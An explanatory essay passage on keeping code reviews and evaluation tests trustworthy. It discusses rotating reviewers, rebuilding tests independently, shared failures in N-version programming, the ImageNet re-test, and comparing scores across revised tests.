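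Changing reviewers is a popular remedy for habituation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Newcomers haven't already accepted the old code, but they also don't know it, and in Chromium OS the reviewers who knew a file best were more likely to catch a security flaw in it. A newcomer with the same training as the old reviewer may also have nearly the same blind spots. The Chromium OS results support choosing people with experience of security fixes over simply adding more reviewers. It seems more sensible to keep a regular reviewer and add someone who works differently, for instance by trying to break the program instead of reading it. The newcomer needs time to learn the code, which can take weeks for a large system.

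The most thorough procedure is to have someone who has not seen the old test learn what it is supposed to establish and write a new one. If the two tests give different results for the same program or model, at least one test is wrong, and people investigate. This takes as much work as writing the original test, plus the time to resolve the differences, but a company could start by rebuilding 50 tasks out of 500.

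The main objection comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which people who worked separately from one specification still made many of the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a later analysis that minor differences in how programmers work would not reduce shared failures much. Whoever writes the new check should therefore start from something other than the old specification. For isLeapYear, that could be a printed calendar for 1900, and for the server test it could be an administrator's account of how backups get lost in practice.

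A rebuilt test can also have flaws, and without further analysis people may blame the models or the old test for them. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original, although their ranking hardly changed. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how the new photographs had been selected.

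Changing a test also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose an old model scored 80% on the old test but gets only 68% on the new one. A new model that scores 75% on the new test is 7 points better than the old model, but it looks worse if its score is compared with the old model's 80%. A company can avoid this confusion by running both tests on several models before it drops the old test, which roughly doubles the evaluation work for a while and must be done while the old models are still available.
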